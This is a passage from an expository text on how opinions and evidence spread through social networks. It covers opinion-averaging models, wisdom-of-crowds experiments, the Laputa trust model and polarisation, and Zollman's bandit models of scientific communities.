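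In a star of *n* people, the central member has *n* units and the others have two each, so the central member's share is *n*/(3*n* − 2). In a wheel, the others have four units each and the share is *n*/(5*n* − 4).

| Network | Central member, 5 people | Each other member, 5 people | Central member, 100 people | Central member, very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 1/3 |
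| Wheel | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 1/5 |
| Ring or complete (no centre) | – | 0.20 | – | – |

### The river inquiry

Suppose the five members of the river inquiry average their weights of evidence, with A at the centre of the wheel and the star. The full evidence has a total weight of −0.5 and supports a belief of 0.38 that the factory is guilty.

| Network | Final weight | Final belief in guilt | Final belief if people average probabilities |
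|---|---|---|---|
| Ring or complete | −0.10 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Wheel | +0.05 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Star | +0.62 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

In the ring and the complete network, everyone ends up favoring the correct verdict, but with too little confidence. The wheel gives A slightly more influence than the others, enough to tip a close case toward guilt. In the star, the group is clearly wrong. The last column shows that the scale also matters. When people average probabilities, A's strong evidence stands out less, and the group in the wheel still favors innocence.

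The star's first two rounds show how A comes to dominate. In the first round, A hears everyone and moves from +3.0 to −0.10, the average of all five opinions. The other four hear only A's original +3.0, and averaging it with their own opinions moves them to between +0.95 and +1.15. In the second round, A averages these four opinions with its own −0.10 and moves back up to +0.83. The four opinions now partly reflect A's own laboratory report, but A treats them as new. The rule allows this double counting because it doesn't track where an opinion came from.

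With anyone else at the centre of the star, the group would settle between −0.24 and −0.33, closer to the full-evidence total than the ring or the complete network gets. This is luck, because the central member's own item happens to point the same way as the total, and its extra influence partly makes up for the confidence lost by averaging.

Averaging still works better for this group than the strongest-item rule, which left all five members of the ring leaning toward guilt. With averaging, every item has at least some effect on the final opinion.

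### What averaging leaves out

The river inquiry makes averaging look better than it is because its evidence is almost evenly balanced. If each of the five instead had an independent item of weight +1, the full evidence would total +5, which supports a belief of 0.99, but the average would be +1, which supports only 0.73. All five would already hold a belief of 0.73 before talking, so repeated averaging would leave them there.

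An average divides the total weight of evidence by the number of people. In a ring or a complete network, someone who knew that five people each had one independent item of evidence could multiply the final average by five to recover the total. This wouldn't work in the star or the wheel, because the items have unequal shares in the average.

Hahn and colleagues measured how often this matters, using a NormAN world with nine possible items of evidence. Three items favour the hypothesis when they are true, three count against it and three are neutral. They generated 800 sets of evidence and gave each simulated person one, three, five or seven of the nine items. They then compared people's first beliefs with the belief that all nine items would support, which was often more extreme than anyone's in the group. Averaging cannot reach such a belief, because an average always lies between the highest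 and lowest opinions that go into it.

The first average would be about right if the arguments for and against were equally strong, but Hahn and colleagues point out that this is unusual for questions of fact. If it is raining, most of the evidence will indicate rain. The gap shrinks when people start with more of the evidence, but they then have less to gain from hearing each other.

Averaging works well when opinions differ because of random error. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, everyone sees the same animal, and overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out. But averaging works badly when opinions differ because each person knows something the others don't, as when one committee member has read the maintenance records and another has tested the mud.

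### Large groups

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked when averaging leads a very large group to the truth. In their model, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, and each person starts with an independent estimate that is right on average but contains some error. They call a series of larger and larger networks "wise" if the probability that everyone's final opinion falls within any given distance of the truth, however small, approaches 1. They prove that this happens if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks to zero as the group grows.

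If the central member of a star keeps a third of the influence, a third of that person's error remains in the final opinion, however many other members there are. When all errors are independent and equally large on average, the typical error of the final opinion is one person's typical error multiplied by the square root of the sum of the squared influences. This factor is 1/3 in a very large star, so a star of a million people is about as accurate as the plain average of nine independent estimates, and a very large wheel is about as accurate as the average of 25.

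Influence can also concentrate in a small group. Suppose every member of the public gives a total weight of 10% to five newspaper columnists, who give 90% of their weight to themselves and each other and 10% to the public. The columnists' combined influence is then one-half, whether the public consists of a hundred people or a hundred million. Golub and Jackson call such a group "prominent", meaning that it stays small as society grows but everyone outside it gives it at least some minimum weight, directly or through others. Under their conditions, a growing society is wise exactly when it has no prominent group.

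A group can agree quickly without being accurate. In a star with equal weights, disagreement among the outer members halves every round, whatever the size of the group, but the group never becomes wise as it grows. In a ring of 50 people, the most persistent differences take about 130 rounds to halve, but all 50 people have equal influence on the final opinion. The complete network is both fast and accurate, since everyone reaches the plain average in one round. Golub and Jackson conclude that speed and accuracy are, in general, unrelated.

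Golub and Jackson's definition of truth suits estimates of a quantity better than it suits the river inquiry, which asks a yes-or-no question about whether the factory is guilty. Beliefs about such a question that are based on partial evidence are not right on average in the theorem's sense. Suppose each of a thousand people has one independent piece of evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. Those whose evidence is correct give the truth a probability of 0.8 and the rest give it 0.2, so the average belief will be close to 0.68. Together they have enough evidence to be practically certain, but a network that meets their condition would still leave everyone at about 0.68.

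### Experiments with estimates

Experiments in which people see their neighbours' guesses can test both parts of the model: how people revise, and how much influence a central position gives them. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, had people look at pictures and estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Everyone first guessed alone, then twice saw their neighbours' average guess and revised their own. Each group had 40 people, either in a network where everyone had four neighbours or in a star. A control group could revise their guesses but saw nobody else's. In all, 1,360 people took part, and there were 13 groups in each network.

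The table gives the error of the groups' mean guesses, in standard deviations of the first guesses. Results for the star network are split by whether the central person's first guess pulled the group's mean toward the truth or away from it.

| Network | Error before talking | Error after two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of neighbours | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Star, centre pulls toward the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
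| Star, centre pulls away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |

The results for the star network fit the averaging model well. The further the central person's first guess was from the group's mean, the further the mean moved in that direction, with a correlation of 0.92. Across all the questions, the star groups' means did not become reliably better or worse. Choosing the central person on past performance would not have improved them, because people who were accurate on one question were hardly more likely to be accurate on another.

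Becker and colleagues also measured how far people moved their guesses. More than 80% of revised guesses lay between the person's previous guess and the average they saw, as the model assumes. People who revised this way gave their own previous guess an average weight of 0.63 in the first revision and 0.74 in the second. If everyone had used these weights, the first guess of the person at the centre of the star would have had a weight of about 44% in the group's final mean, compared with 2.5% in its initial mean.

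The results for the equal network are harder to explain with the simple model. If everyone has the same number of neighbours and gives their own opinion the same weight, averaging brings guesses closer together but cannot change their mean. Individuals improved, as the model predicts, and their average error fell by 23%. But the error of the mean also fell, by 10%, while in the control groups it didn't change significantly.

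In a dissertation with the same title, Becker (2018) explains this by differences in how readily people change their minds. People whose first guesses were more accurate revised them less, even allowing for how far they were from their neighbours' average. In the averaging model, if everyone has the same number of neighbours, a person's influence is inversely proportional to the fraction of the way they move toward their neighbours' average in each round, so someone who moves a fifth of the way has twice the influence of someone who moves two-fifths. The mean therefore shifted toward the more accurate people's guesses, and it improved most in groups where the link between accuracy and smaller revisions was strongest.

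Such stubbornness helps only if it goes with accuracy. In the river inquiry, A has the best reason to be confident. If A moved a fifth of the way toward the neighbours' average in each round and everyone else moved two-fifths, even the ring would settle at +0.42, on the wrong side.

### When a strong centre helps

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, show that whether equal or unequal influence works better depends on the group's first guesses. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in 99 groups, including the one by Becker and colleagues. Groups with unequal influence tended to do better when a few people's guesses were far too high, while groups with equal influence did better when the guesses were spread more evenly around the middle. Equal influence is therefore not always safer, although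 Golub and Jackson's theorem and Becker's results might suggest that it is.

Suppose a jar contains 120 sweets, nine people guess 100 and one guesses 2,000. The plain average is 290. Now suppose one person, chosen at random, gets a third of the influence and all ten share the rest equally. There is a nine in ten chance that this person guessed 100, which improves the result to 227, and a one in ten chance that they guessed 2,000, which worsens it to 860.

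In their theoretical analysis, Almaatouq and colleagues consider how often unequal influence gives the better answer, which in this example is 90% of the time. But the average error is 170 sweets either way, and the worst error is much larger with unequal influence. They acknowledge that the comparison can depend on how one scores errors. A group that needs to avoid a disastrous mistake has less reason to want unequal influence. The group in this example could also deal with the extreme guess by taking the median, which is 100.

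Their analysis of the experiments also assumes that any exchange of guesses makes influence less equal than in the plain average of the first guesses. This seems reasonable, since some people are always more persuasive or more stubborn than others, but it means "unequal influence" covers much more than star networks.

### Fewer neighbours

Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson's *The kind of group you want to belong to* (2015) reports two experiments in which groups in small-world networks were more accurate than groups in complete networks. Averaging predicts a small difference in the other direction, because a complete network gives everyone equal influence, while people in a small-world network have slightly different numbers of neighbours.

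Jönsson and colleagues explain the result with an equation for the error of a group's mean guess:

squared error of the mean = members' average squared error − variance of their guesses

If the average squared error is 100 and the variance is 64, the squared error of the mean is 36. If talking reduces the average squared error to 60 and the variance to 40, the squared error of the mean falls to 20. But if the variance falls to 10 instead, the squared error of the mean rises to 50, even though the members have improved just as much on average. Jönsson and colleagues argue that a good network lets people learn from each other without making their guesses too similar. The equation is always true, so it shows what must have changed but not why people in the two networks revised their guesses differently.

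Volzhanin, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *Individual Belief Revision Dynamics in a Group Context*, looked at how 38 students in the small-world groups revised their guesses. The groups had 7 to 13 members, who sat in the same room but communicated only through computers. They estimated percentages, such as how much of Sweden is agricultural land, over eight rounds. From the second round on, each member saw the latest answers of two to five others without knowing whose they were.

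Volzhanin and colleagues tested how well several rules predicted each person's next answer, including a weighted average, the median, and an average that left out the answer furthest from the person's own. None did as well as predicting that people would repeat their previous answer. People did change their answers, but usually by only one or two percentage points.

The timing of the changes also didn't fit a model with fixed weights. The rules predicted too much change in the first revision and too little in the second, as though people took more notice of others once they had heard from them twice. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people gave their own guesses more weight the second time. The two experiments used different tasks and displays, and it isn't clear which of these differences matters.

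### Experiments with yes-or-no guesses

When people see only yes-or-no guesses, the simplest averaging rule becomes "go with the majority among yourself and your neighbours". A group that follows this rule may never reach agreement. For example, if two tightly connected groups of nine have only one link between them, and most people in one group start with "yes" while most in the other start with "no", each group settles permanently on its own majority answer. If they averaged numbers instead, the single link would eventually bring everyone to the same opinion.

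In experiments of this type, each participant receives a private clue that is probably right, then guesses repeatedly while seeing their neighbours' guesses. Grimm and Mengel (2020), in *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks*, varied the network and how much participants knew about it. Telling participants about the network changed how many of them guessed correctly. This information should make no difference to people who simply follow the majority, because they use only the guesses they see.

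Grimm and Mengel found that the averaging rule fitted more individual decisions than ideal Bayesian reasoning did. But each model correctly predicted only about 25–30% of the beliefs that groups agreed on. People gave less weight to neighbours whose information overlapped, though they did this more crudely than a Bayesian would. They seem to have been partly aware of double counting, which the averaging rule does not correct for.

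The best description may also depend on who takes part. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing models of social learning on networks*, ran similar experiments with 665 people in Indian villages and 350 university students in Mexico. They assumed that each person was either a Bayesian or a follower of the averaging rule, and estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesians. Because this method assigns everyone to one of the two types, it can show which model fits better but not whether either fits well.

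*Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2025) gives reason to doubt both. The researchers ran 410 games on seven networks of 18 people. Players could see a map of their network and all their neighbours' past guesses. Each clue had a 70% chance of being right. A game ended when nobody had changed their guess for three rounds. The researchers counted the answer that most of the clues supported as correct, even in the ten games where it was false, so they measured agreement with the full evidence.

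In the complete network, everyone can see all 18 first guesses after one round, and both models predict that everyone will side with the majority from then on, but the group rarely became unanimous. Across all networks, more than 92% of first guesses matched the person's clue, so the guesses were good evidence. But people in the minority too often stuck with their own first guess, especially when the majority was small. The complete network still did better than the others, and only one of its 46 games ended with most members wrong.

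The averaging model can be extended by giving people extra weight on their own opinions. If opinions are numbers and everyone has the same number of neighbours and the same extra weight, this only slows the group down and leaves the final average unchanged. With yes-or-no guesses, it can stop a person from ever switching. Agranov and colleagues report that neither model fits the data, even with self-weight or random mistakes added.

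The experiments conflict most sharply with the averaging model in networks where one person is linked to everyone else, including the star. In the model, the central person's first opinion can carry too much weight, but in these experiments people gave too little weight to the central person's second guess. By then, the central person has seen everyone's first guess and knows more than anybody else, so the others should copy the central person from the third round on. Many didn't, and the central people were too slow to give up their first guess when most of the others disagreed. As a result, these networks did no better when more of the clues were right.

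The river inquiry shows why it matters whether others copy the central person's first opinion or the updated one. After the first round in the star, A's opinion is −0.10, the plain average of all five. If the other four had then adopted that opinion and everyone had stopped, the star would have done as well as the complete network. It did worse because the four averaged in A's first opinion, and A then averaged in their updated opinions.

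Agranov and colleagues tested whether distrust of the central person was to blame. They used a network of 18 people in which nine were all linked to each other, and one of those nine was also the only contact of the remaining nine. In a new set of games, this central person received no clue, and everyone knew it. Having no first impression to cling to eliminated more than 70% of the mistakes that central people had made when their own clue was in the minority. The others also copied the central person more often, and the group became more accurate even though it had one fewer clue.

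## When people trust those who agree with them

Someone who hears only a conclusion has to decide how much to trust the person who gave it. If that person has made many predictions before, the listener can count how many came true. For a one-off question, such as whether a factory polluted a river, there is often no such record. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, describe two ways to judge reliability without one. The listener can assume that unknown sources are moderately reliable, say right two-thirds of the time, and keep that estimate fixed. Or the listener can trust sources more or less depending on how plausible their claims sound.

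Experiments suggest that people judge sources by what they say, and some philosophers have defended this as rational. It seems sensible to trust a stranger less after hearing them insist that the Earth is flat. On a disputed question, however, judging sources this way means that people come to trust those who agree with them.

### The Laputa model

Laputa is a computer model of groups whose members judge their sources in this way. Olsson recalls that he and Staffan Angere, then his doctoral student, started work on it partly because an influential model of opinion averaging left out how reliable people consider each other to be.

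The simulated people want to know whether a single claim is true. They get reports from the world, through their own observations and experiments, and from their neighbours. Each report is either "true" or "false". At each step, a person has some chance of getting a report from the world, and these reports are right with a fixed probability. People whose belief in the claim exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8, may tell their neighbours that it is true. Those whose belief is below 0.2 may say that it is false, and the rest keep quiet.

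Each person also has a degree of trust in every source, including their own observations. Masterton and Olsson (2013), in *Argumentation and Belief Updating in Social Networks*, define trust as a belief about the source's reliability, which is the probability that it gives the right answer when it gives one. People don't know this probability, so they spread their belief over all the values from 0 to 1. If *T* is the average of these values, Bayes' rule gives:

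- after a report that the claim is true: new odds = old odds × *T* / (1 − *T*)
- after a report that the claim is false: new odds = old odds × (1 − *T*) / *T*

With an average trust of 2/3, a report doubles or halves the odds that the claim is true, which is a weight of 0.69 either way. With a trust of 0.5, it has no effect. If trust is below 0.5, the listener takes "it's true" as evidence that the claim is false.

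The same report also changes the listener's trust. Let *C* be the listener's belief in the claim before the report. After a report that the claim is true, the new trust in each possible reliability *r* is:

old trust in *r* × (*rC* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *C*)) / (*TC* + (1 − *T*)(1 − *C*))

For a report that the claim is false, *C* and 1 − *C* change places.

Suppose a listener gives the claim a probability of 0.8 and has an average trust of 2/3 in a source, treating each possible reliability as likely in proportion to its value. Learning that the source was right this time would raise their trust to 0.75, and learning that it was wrong would lower it to 0.5. They can't find out which is true, so their new trust is an average of the two, weighted by how likely they now think it is that the report was right.

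| Report | New belief in the claim | Probability that the report is right | New trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| "True" (expected) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| "False" (unexpected) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

The listener takes the unexpected report seriously, since their belief drops from 0.8 to 0.67. But they will give the next report from the source that agreed a weight of 0.96, and the next from the source that disagreed a weight of only 0.34. Listeners who are undecided when they hear a report don't change their trust in its source, because they have no opinion to compare the report with.

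### When distrust feeds itself

People in Laputa can even learn to distrust their own accurate observations. Angere and Olsson (2017), in *Publish Late, Publish Rarely!*, give the example of someone who initially gives a true claim a probability of slightly less than 0.14. This person has an average trust of 0.67 in their own inquiries and then gets 50 correct results in a row. Angere and Olsson tried three ways of spreading the trust around this average. One led the person to the truth, another left them undecided, and the third convinced them that the claim was false.

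The trust distribution in the earlier example also leads to the wrong answer here. The first two correct results raise the person's belief from 0.14 to 0.29. Because both were unexpected, they also lower the person's trust in their own inquiries from 0.67 to just under 0.5. Every correct result then counts as evidence against the claim, which makes the next one even more unexpected.

This vicious circle arises from how people in Laputa store their belief and their trust, not from Bayes' rule. They store the two separately after each report, and so lose track of how they are connected. If the claim is true, a source that has supported it every time has been right every time. A reasoner who kept track of this connection would multiply the original odds of the claim by *n* + 1 after *n* results in its favour. Starting from a belief of 0.14, they would favour the claim after six such results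 and believe it to degree 0.89 after 50.

### How one opinion turns into many

Laputa's other simplification, which has more to do with networks, is that listeners treat every report as independent evidence, even if several neighbours are repeating the same rumour or one neighbour keeps repeating the same opinion.

Suppose five people start undecided about a false claim. By chance, C gets two misleading results supporting the claim, and nobody else has any evidence. To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone has a fixed trust of 2/3 in every source, and in each round everyone whose belief is above 0.6 tells all their neighbours that the claim is true. In the ring, the order is A, B, C, D, E.

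| | Complete: C | Complete: the others | Ring: C | Ring: B and D | Ring: A and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After round 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| After round 2 | 0.985 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| After round 3 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The full-evidence belief is 0.80 throughout, because the group never has more than C's two results. In the complete network, everyone is practically certain after three rounds. Each would then need nine or ten correct results of their own to get back to 0.5. In the ring, A and E would need only three, so the group has more time to find out that it is wrong. If people also updated their trust, they would trust each other more with every round, and a correct result would make them doubt their own inquiries.

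If C had instead shown everyone the two results, all five would have stopped at 0.80, however often anyone repeated them. This is why extra links help people who pass on labelled evidence and can hurt people in Laputa. An extra link can bring both labelled evidence and unlabelled opinions sooner, but listeners ignore repeats of labelled evidence and count each repeat of an unlabelled opinion as new evidence.

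Clustering has a similar effect. If A's neighbours B and C also talk to each other, A hears C's opinion from C and again through B. Without the link between B and C, B's reports would be more likely to reflect evidence A hasn't heard.

Hahn and colleagues measured these effects in *Truth tracking performance of social networks*, using the same model of belief and trust. Their simulated people started undecided and could consult outside sources as well as each other. The researchers compared a wide range of networks by "collective competence", which is how likely the members are to converge on the truth by talking. The average number of neighbours and the amount of clustering together accounted for 96% of the variation in competence between networks. Networks with more of either did worse, and some or all of their members were more likely to lock into a false opinion.

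The 96% figure measures how well these two quantities predict which of the sampled networks will do better than others. It doesn't measure how much accuracy a group loses when it adds links. A committee of five choosing between a ring and a complete network therefore can't use it to estimate how much the choice matters.

Hahn (2023), in *Individuals, Collectives, and Individuals in Collectives*, uses data from the same simulations to show that structure affects accuracy even among networks with the same number of members and links. Two people with the same abilities, the same evidence from the world and the same number of neighbours can still differ in accuracy because of their positions in the network. What a person hears from their neighbours depends on who else those neighbours talk to, which the person may not know.

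### Speaking only when sure

Angere and Olsson suspected that dense networks do badly because they fill up with low-quality information. They tested this in 25,000 runs of a simulation, each with 25 researchers and 25 steps. On average, the researchers' own results were right 55% of the time in one version and 75% in the other. Some researchers had many more links than others, as in real scientific collaborations. How much a group communicates depends on how many links it has and how often people use them. Angere and Olsson varied the first and let the second vary at random.

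Angere and Olsson scored each group mainly by how far its members' average belief moved toward the truth. When people could say whatever they believed as often as they liked, groups in denser networks generally did worse. But denser networks did better if people spoke only when they were nearly certain and repeated themselves only when they had new supporting evidence. They conclude that scientists should be wary of the common advice to "publish early, publish often".

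In the five-person example, suppose the rule against repetition counts only a person's own results as new evidence. C then speaks once, and nobody else may speak. In the complete network, this moves the other four to 0.67, closer than before to the full-evidence belief of 0.80. In the ring, only B and D hear from C, so the group benefits from having more links. If hearing from a neighbour also counted as new evidence, the rule would not stop the opinion from spreading. B could pass it on after hearing it from C, and C could speak again after hearing it from B.

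Requiring near-certainty helps in a different way. If C may speak only when their belief is above 0.9, C needs at least four more results for the claim than against it. Four such results have a total weight of 2.8, while a listener with a trust of 2/3 gives each report from C a weight of 0.69. The listener could therefore hear C repeat the report four times without giving C's evidence too much weight. However, people with weaker evidence say nothing, so the group never uses what they know.

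Angere and Olsson found that the rules also involve a trade-off between bringing people closer to the truth on average and keeping their beliefs similar. The simulations cover only simple questions that each researcher can investigate alone. When different people work on different parts of a question, they have to talk to each other to answer it.

### Accuracy and polarisation

The 2024 simulations by Hahn and colleagues separate the effects of trust from those of communication. In half of the groups, people updated their trust in each source, starting from an average of 0.66. In the other half, trust stayed fixed at that value. As in the earlier study of voters, each person had a "shadow" who got the same reports from the world but never talked to anyone. The groups had 30, 60 or 90 people in small-world networks. Reports from the world were right 55%, 66% or 75% of the time, and each person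 received about five over 50 steps.

Surprisingly, people who updated their trust in their sources were only about as accurate as people who never tried to work out how reliable their sources were. Talking sometimes made people more accurate than the shadows and sometimes less, and network size had no consistent effect on accuracy.

Hahn and colleagues counted a group as polarised if at least one member's degree of belief in the claim was above 0.999 and at least one other's was below 0.001. Updating trust and talking each made polarisation more common. Together they could increase it by more than the sum of their separate effects, especially in larger networks. Shadows with fixed trust never became polarised at any group size. Hahn and colleagues take this to suggest that larger groups polarised more because of communication, and not simply because they had more members who might hold extreme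 beliefs.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. With a fixed trust of 0.66, a person needs at least eleven more reports on one side than on the other to get past 0.999. Fewer than one shadow in a hundred would receive even eleven reports in total, so these shadows could hardly have become polarised in a group of any size. By contrast, someone who starts undecided and updates their trust can get there with seven reports in a row for the same side, because each one makes them trust the source more. The results for people who did talk are stronger evidence, because some of these groups became polarised even with fixed trust, and the few reports they had from the world could not have polarised them without repetition.

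### Is the result built into the model?

Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2021), in *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents*, expected groups of rational people to converge, or at least not to polarise. But when they ran Laputa with groups of 50, they found polarisation under a broad range of conditions. Olsson, in *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, agrees that polarisation is a very robust feature of the model. Pallavicini and colleagues say we can either accept that this kind of polarisation is rational, if following Bayes' rule is what makes people rational, or conclude that the model is missing something, if the polarisation seems irrational.

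They think Laputa lacks a response to *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how well one has judged other evidence. If several independent sources all disagree with you, you have a strong reason to think you are mistaken. When a trusted source contradicts their opinion, people in Laputa become less sure of it, but they also trust the source less. They never reconsider whether they should have trusted their earlier evidence so much.

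Laputa can't support Pallavicini and colleagues' conclusion that Bayesian reasoning in general lacks this ability, because its simulated people depart from Bayes' rule by treating connected sources as independent and by storing belief and trust separately. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's theorem implies that two ideal Bayesians who start with the same prior beliefs and keep telling each other their current beliefs will end up agreeing. The simulations are better evidence about people who take these shortcuts than about ideal Bayesians.

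One defence of the model is that each message stands for a new argument. Masterton and Olsson prefer this reading, on which "C says that the claim is true" means that C has given the listener a reason they hadn't heard for believing it. If so, listeners are right to change their beliefs each time. But the model doesn't limit the number of arguments. In the example of the five people, C's two results lead to 44 messages in the complete network, four in the first round and 20 in each of the next two. A real group couldn't come up with nearly enough new arguments to support that many messages. In NormAN, by contrast, people run out of new evidence to share and their beliefs settle.

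Trusting those who agree can also lead to disagreement in models other than Laputa. In a model by Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), people face a series of questions and judge how accurate their sources are by comparing reports with their own reasoning. Small biases in that reasoning can lead to large differences in whom they trust and what they believe. The disagreement can be about as large among people who hear diverse sources as among people who hear only like-minded ones. Lasting division doesn't require distrust, since Assaad and Hahn's simulated groups stayed divided merely because people held back their weaker evidence.

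Angere and Olsson defend the assumption that sources are independent on practical grounds. People don't usually suspect that the others they talk to are colluding, and they may have no way to discover hidden connections, so assuming independence may be the best they can do. Even someone who knew the whole network could face the calculation that Hązła and colleagues proved intractable in the worst case.

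This defence works better for opinions that come back through other people than for plain repetition. A listener doesn't need to know the network to notice that C has said the same thing three times. But ignoring repetition would not be enough. If the five people in the example counted each neighbour only once, the four without evidence would still reach 0.94 in the complete network, compared with 0.80 in the ring. In the complete network, each of them would count C's opinion once from C and three more times from people who got it from C.

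Real people seem to fall between Laputa's listeners and ideal ones. Grimm and Mengel's participants made some allowance for overlapping information. Experimental results on density are mixed. Complete networks did worse than small-world ones in the study by Jönsson and colleagues, but did best in the yes-or-no games run by Agranov and colleagues. Players in those games could look up past guesses to tell a first impression from a repetition of what others had said, and they gave other people's guesses too little weight, whereas people in Laputa give them too much.

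## When the group must also gather its evidence

In the models so far, people receive evidence whatever they believe. Laputa's simulated people keep getting reports from the world even when they are sure of the answer, and the river committee's five items exist whether or not anyone suspects the factory. But people often have to look for evidence, and their beliefs affect where they look. A doctor who has given up on a new drug stops prescribing it and learns nothing more about it. In such cases, sharing evidence can make a group less likely to find the truth, even if everyone shares honestly and reasons well.

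### Two treatments

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal introduced the standard model of this problem in 1998. It is a *bandit problem*, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing several machines must decide how long to keep trying each before settling on the one that seems to pay best.

In the medical version, everyone knows that an old treatment cures half of all patients. A new one cures either slightly more than half, 0.5 + *ε*, or slightly less, 0.5 − *ε*, and nobody knows which. In each round, every doctor gives *n* patients whichever treatment the doctor thinks is better, then sees their own results and those of their neighbours. Only results from the new treatment are informative, because the old one's success rate is already known. If *k* of the *n* patients on the new treatment recover, the odds that it is the better one change as follows:

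new odds = old odds × ((0.5 + *ε*) / (0.5 − *ε*))^(2*k* − *n*)

The exponent is the number of recoveries minus the number of failures, so a recovery and a failure cancel out.

Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), gives an example with four researchers, A to D. His figures are consistent with a new treatment that cures either 60% or 40% of patients. C and D think it is probably better than the old treatment, so they try it on one patient each, while A and B stay with the old one. The new treatment is better, but both patients fail to recover. Each failure multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 2/3. The last column shows a ring in the order A, C, B, D, so C and D are not neighbours.

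| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better | After one round, complete network | After one round, ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

In the complete network, all four now prefer the old treatment. Nobody will try the new one again, so no new evidence can correct the mistake. Two failures in a row happen 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

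In the ring, D hasn't heard about C's patient and keeps using the better treatment, which gives that treatment a second chance. But D will stop as soon as later failures outnumber later recoveries, and if D works alone, there is only a one in three chance that D never stops.

### Rings, wheels and complete networks

Bala and Goyal proved that an infinitely long line of people, each linked to the person on either side, is certain to settle on the better option under mild assumptions about their initial beliefs. If everyone also sees the results of a small "royal family", the group can settle on the worse option.

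Zollman used simulations to find out whether something similar happens in small groups. The new treatment was always slightly better, with a success rate of 50.1%. Each simulated scientist started with a random belief between 0 and 1 and tried their preferred option 1,000 times per round. A run ended when everyone had abandoned the new treatment or everyone was more than 99.99% sure that it was better. Zollman ran the simulation 10,000 times for each network.

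At every group size up to ten, groups in a ring were right most often, followed by those in a wheel and then those in a complete network. The complete network was the fastest and the ring the slowest. Everyone in a complete network has the same number of links, yet it did worse than the wheel, so the wheel's unequal links couldn't be the main problem.

Zollman then tested every possible connected network of three to six people. Among networks of six, density predicted success better than any other common measure, and clustering was the only other measure that significantly improved the prediction. Success was more likely with lower density and with less clustering. Four of the five most accurate networks had so few links that losing any one would have split the group. Success rates for networks of six ranged from about 80% to 90%, and the average time to success ranged from about 200 rounds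 to well over 1,000.

Probability theory explains these figures. In a complete network, everyone sees the same results, so everyone's log-odds move by the same amount. Trials end when the evidence against the new treatment outweighs the initial confidence of its most hopeful member. If the treatment is in fact better, the probability that the evidence ever reaches *r* to 1 against it is at most 1/*r*, and very close to 1/*r* if the evidence arrives in small amounts. A group whose most hopeful member starts at 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, will therefore give up on the better treatment about one time in nine. Averaged over random starting beliefs, a complete network should fail about 19% of the time with six people, 11% with ten and 1% with a hundred.

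Now suppose that the doctors work alone and compare results only at the end. Each has a 69% chance of ending up wrong, because half start out preferring the old treatment and never try the new one, and others give up on the new one after bad luck. But the chance that all of them end up wrong is only 11% in a group of six (0.693⁶) and less than 3% in a group of ten. If even one doctor keeps using the new treatment, that doctor's results can eventually convince the rest. A sparse network works in a similar way, because it keeps people's evidence partly separate but still lets a success spread. For six people, this calculation gives success rates of 81% and 89%, which are close to the two ends of Zollman's range.

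Zollman also compared 100 runs of the complete six-person network with 100 runs of the most accurate six-person network. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed treatment in the complete network as in the other. When only one person was still trying the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody trying it in the next round.

These simulations leave out the harm done by continuing to use a bad treatment. If the new treatment is worse, every network eventually drops it, but a sparse network generally takes longer, so more patients receive it.

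In Zollman's second version of the model, published in 2010, people can hold a wider range of beliefs about how well each option works. Sparse networks again did better. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains that in this version strong initial opinions can also keep people trying both options, because such opinions are harder to shift. But when very strong opinions were combined with sparse links, many groups still had not agreed after 10,000 rounds. Groups benefit from *transient diversity*, in which people pursue different options for long enough to find the best one and then converge on it.

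Research on stomach ulcers may have lacked this diversity. In 1954, a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers abandoned the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the theory decades later and received a Nobel Prize in 2005.

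### Only hard problems

Zollman had written that the ring would beat the wheel, and the wheel would beat the complete network, whatever values the model used. Rosenstock and colleagues checked this by comparing the ring and the complete network over a much wider range of values. They varied the better option's success rate from 50.1% to 70%, the number of trials per round from 1 to 6,000, and the group's size from 4 to 100, and ran each combination at least 10,000 times.

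In most of this range, they found no difference in accuracy. With ten people and 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage shrinks because misleading results become rarer as the better option's success rate rises. At a true rate of 50.1%, about 46% of batches of 1,000 trials make the better option look worse, compared with 25% at 51% and 5% at 52.5%.

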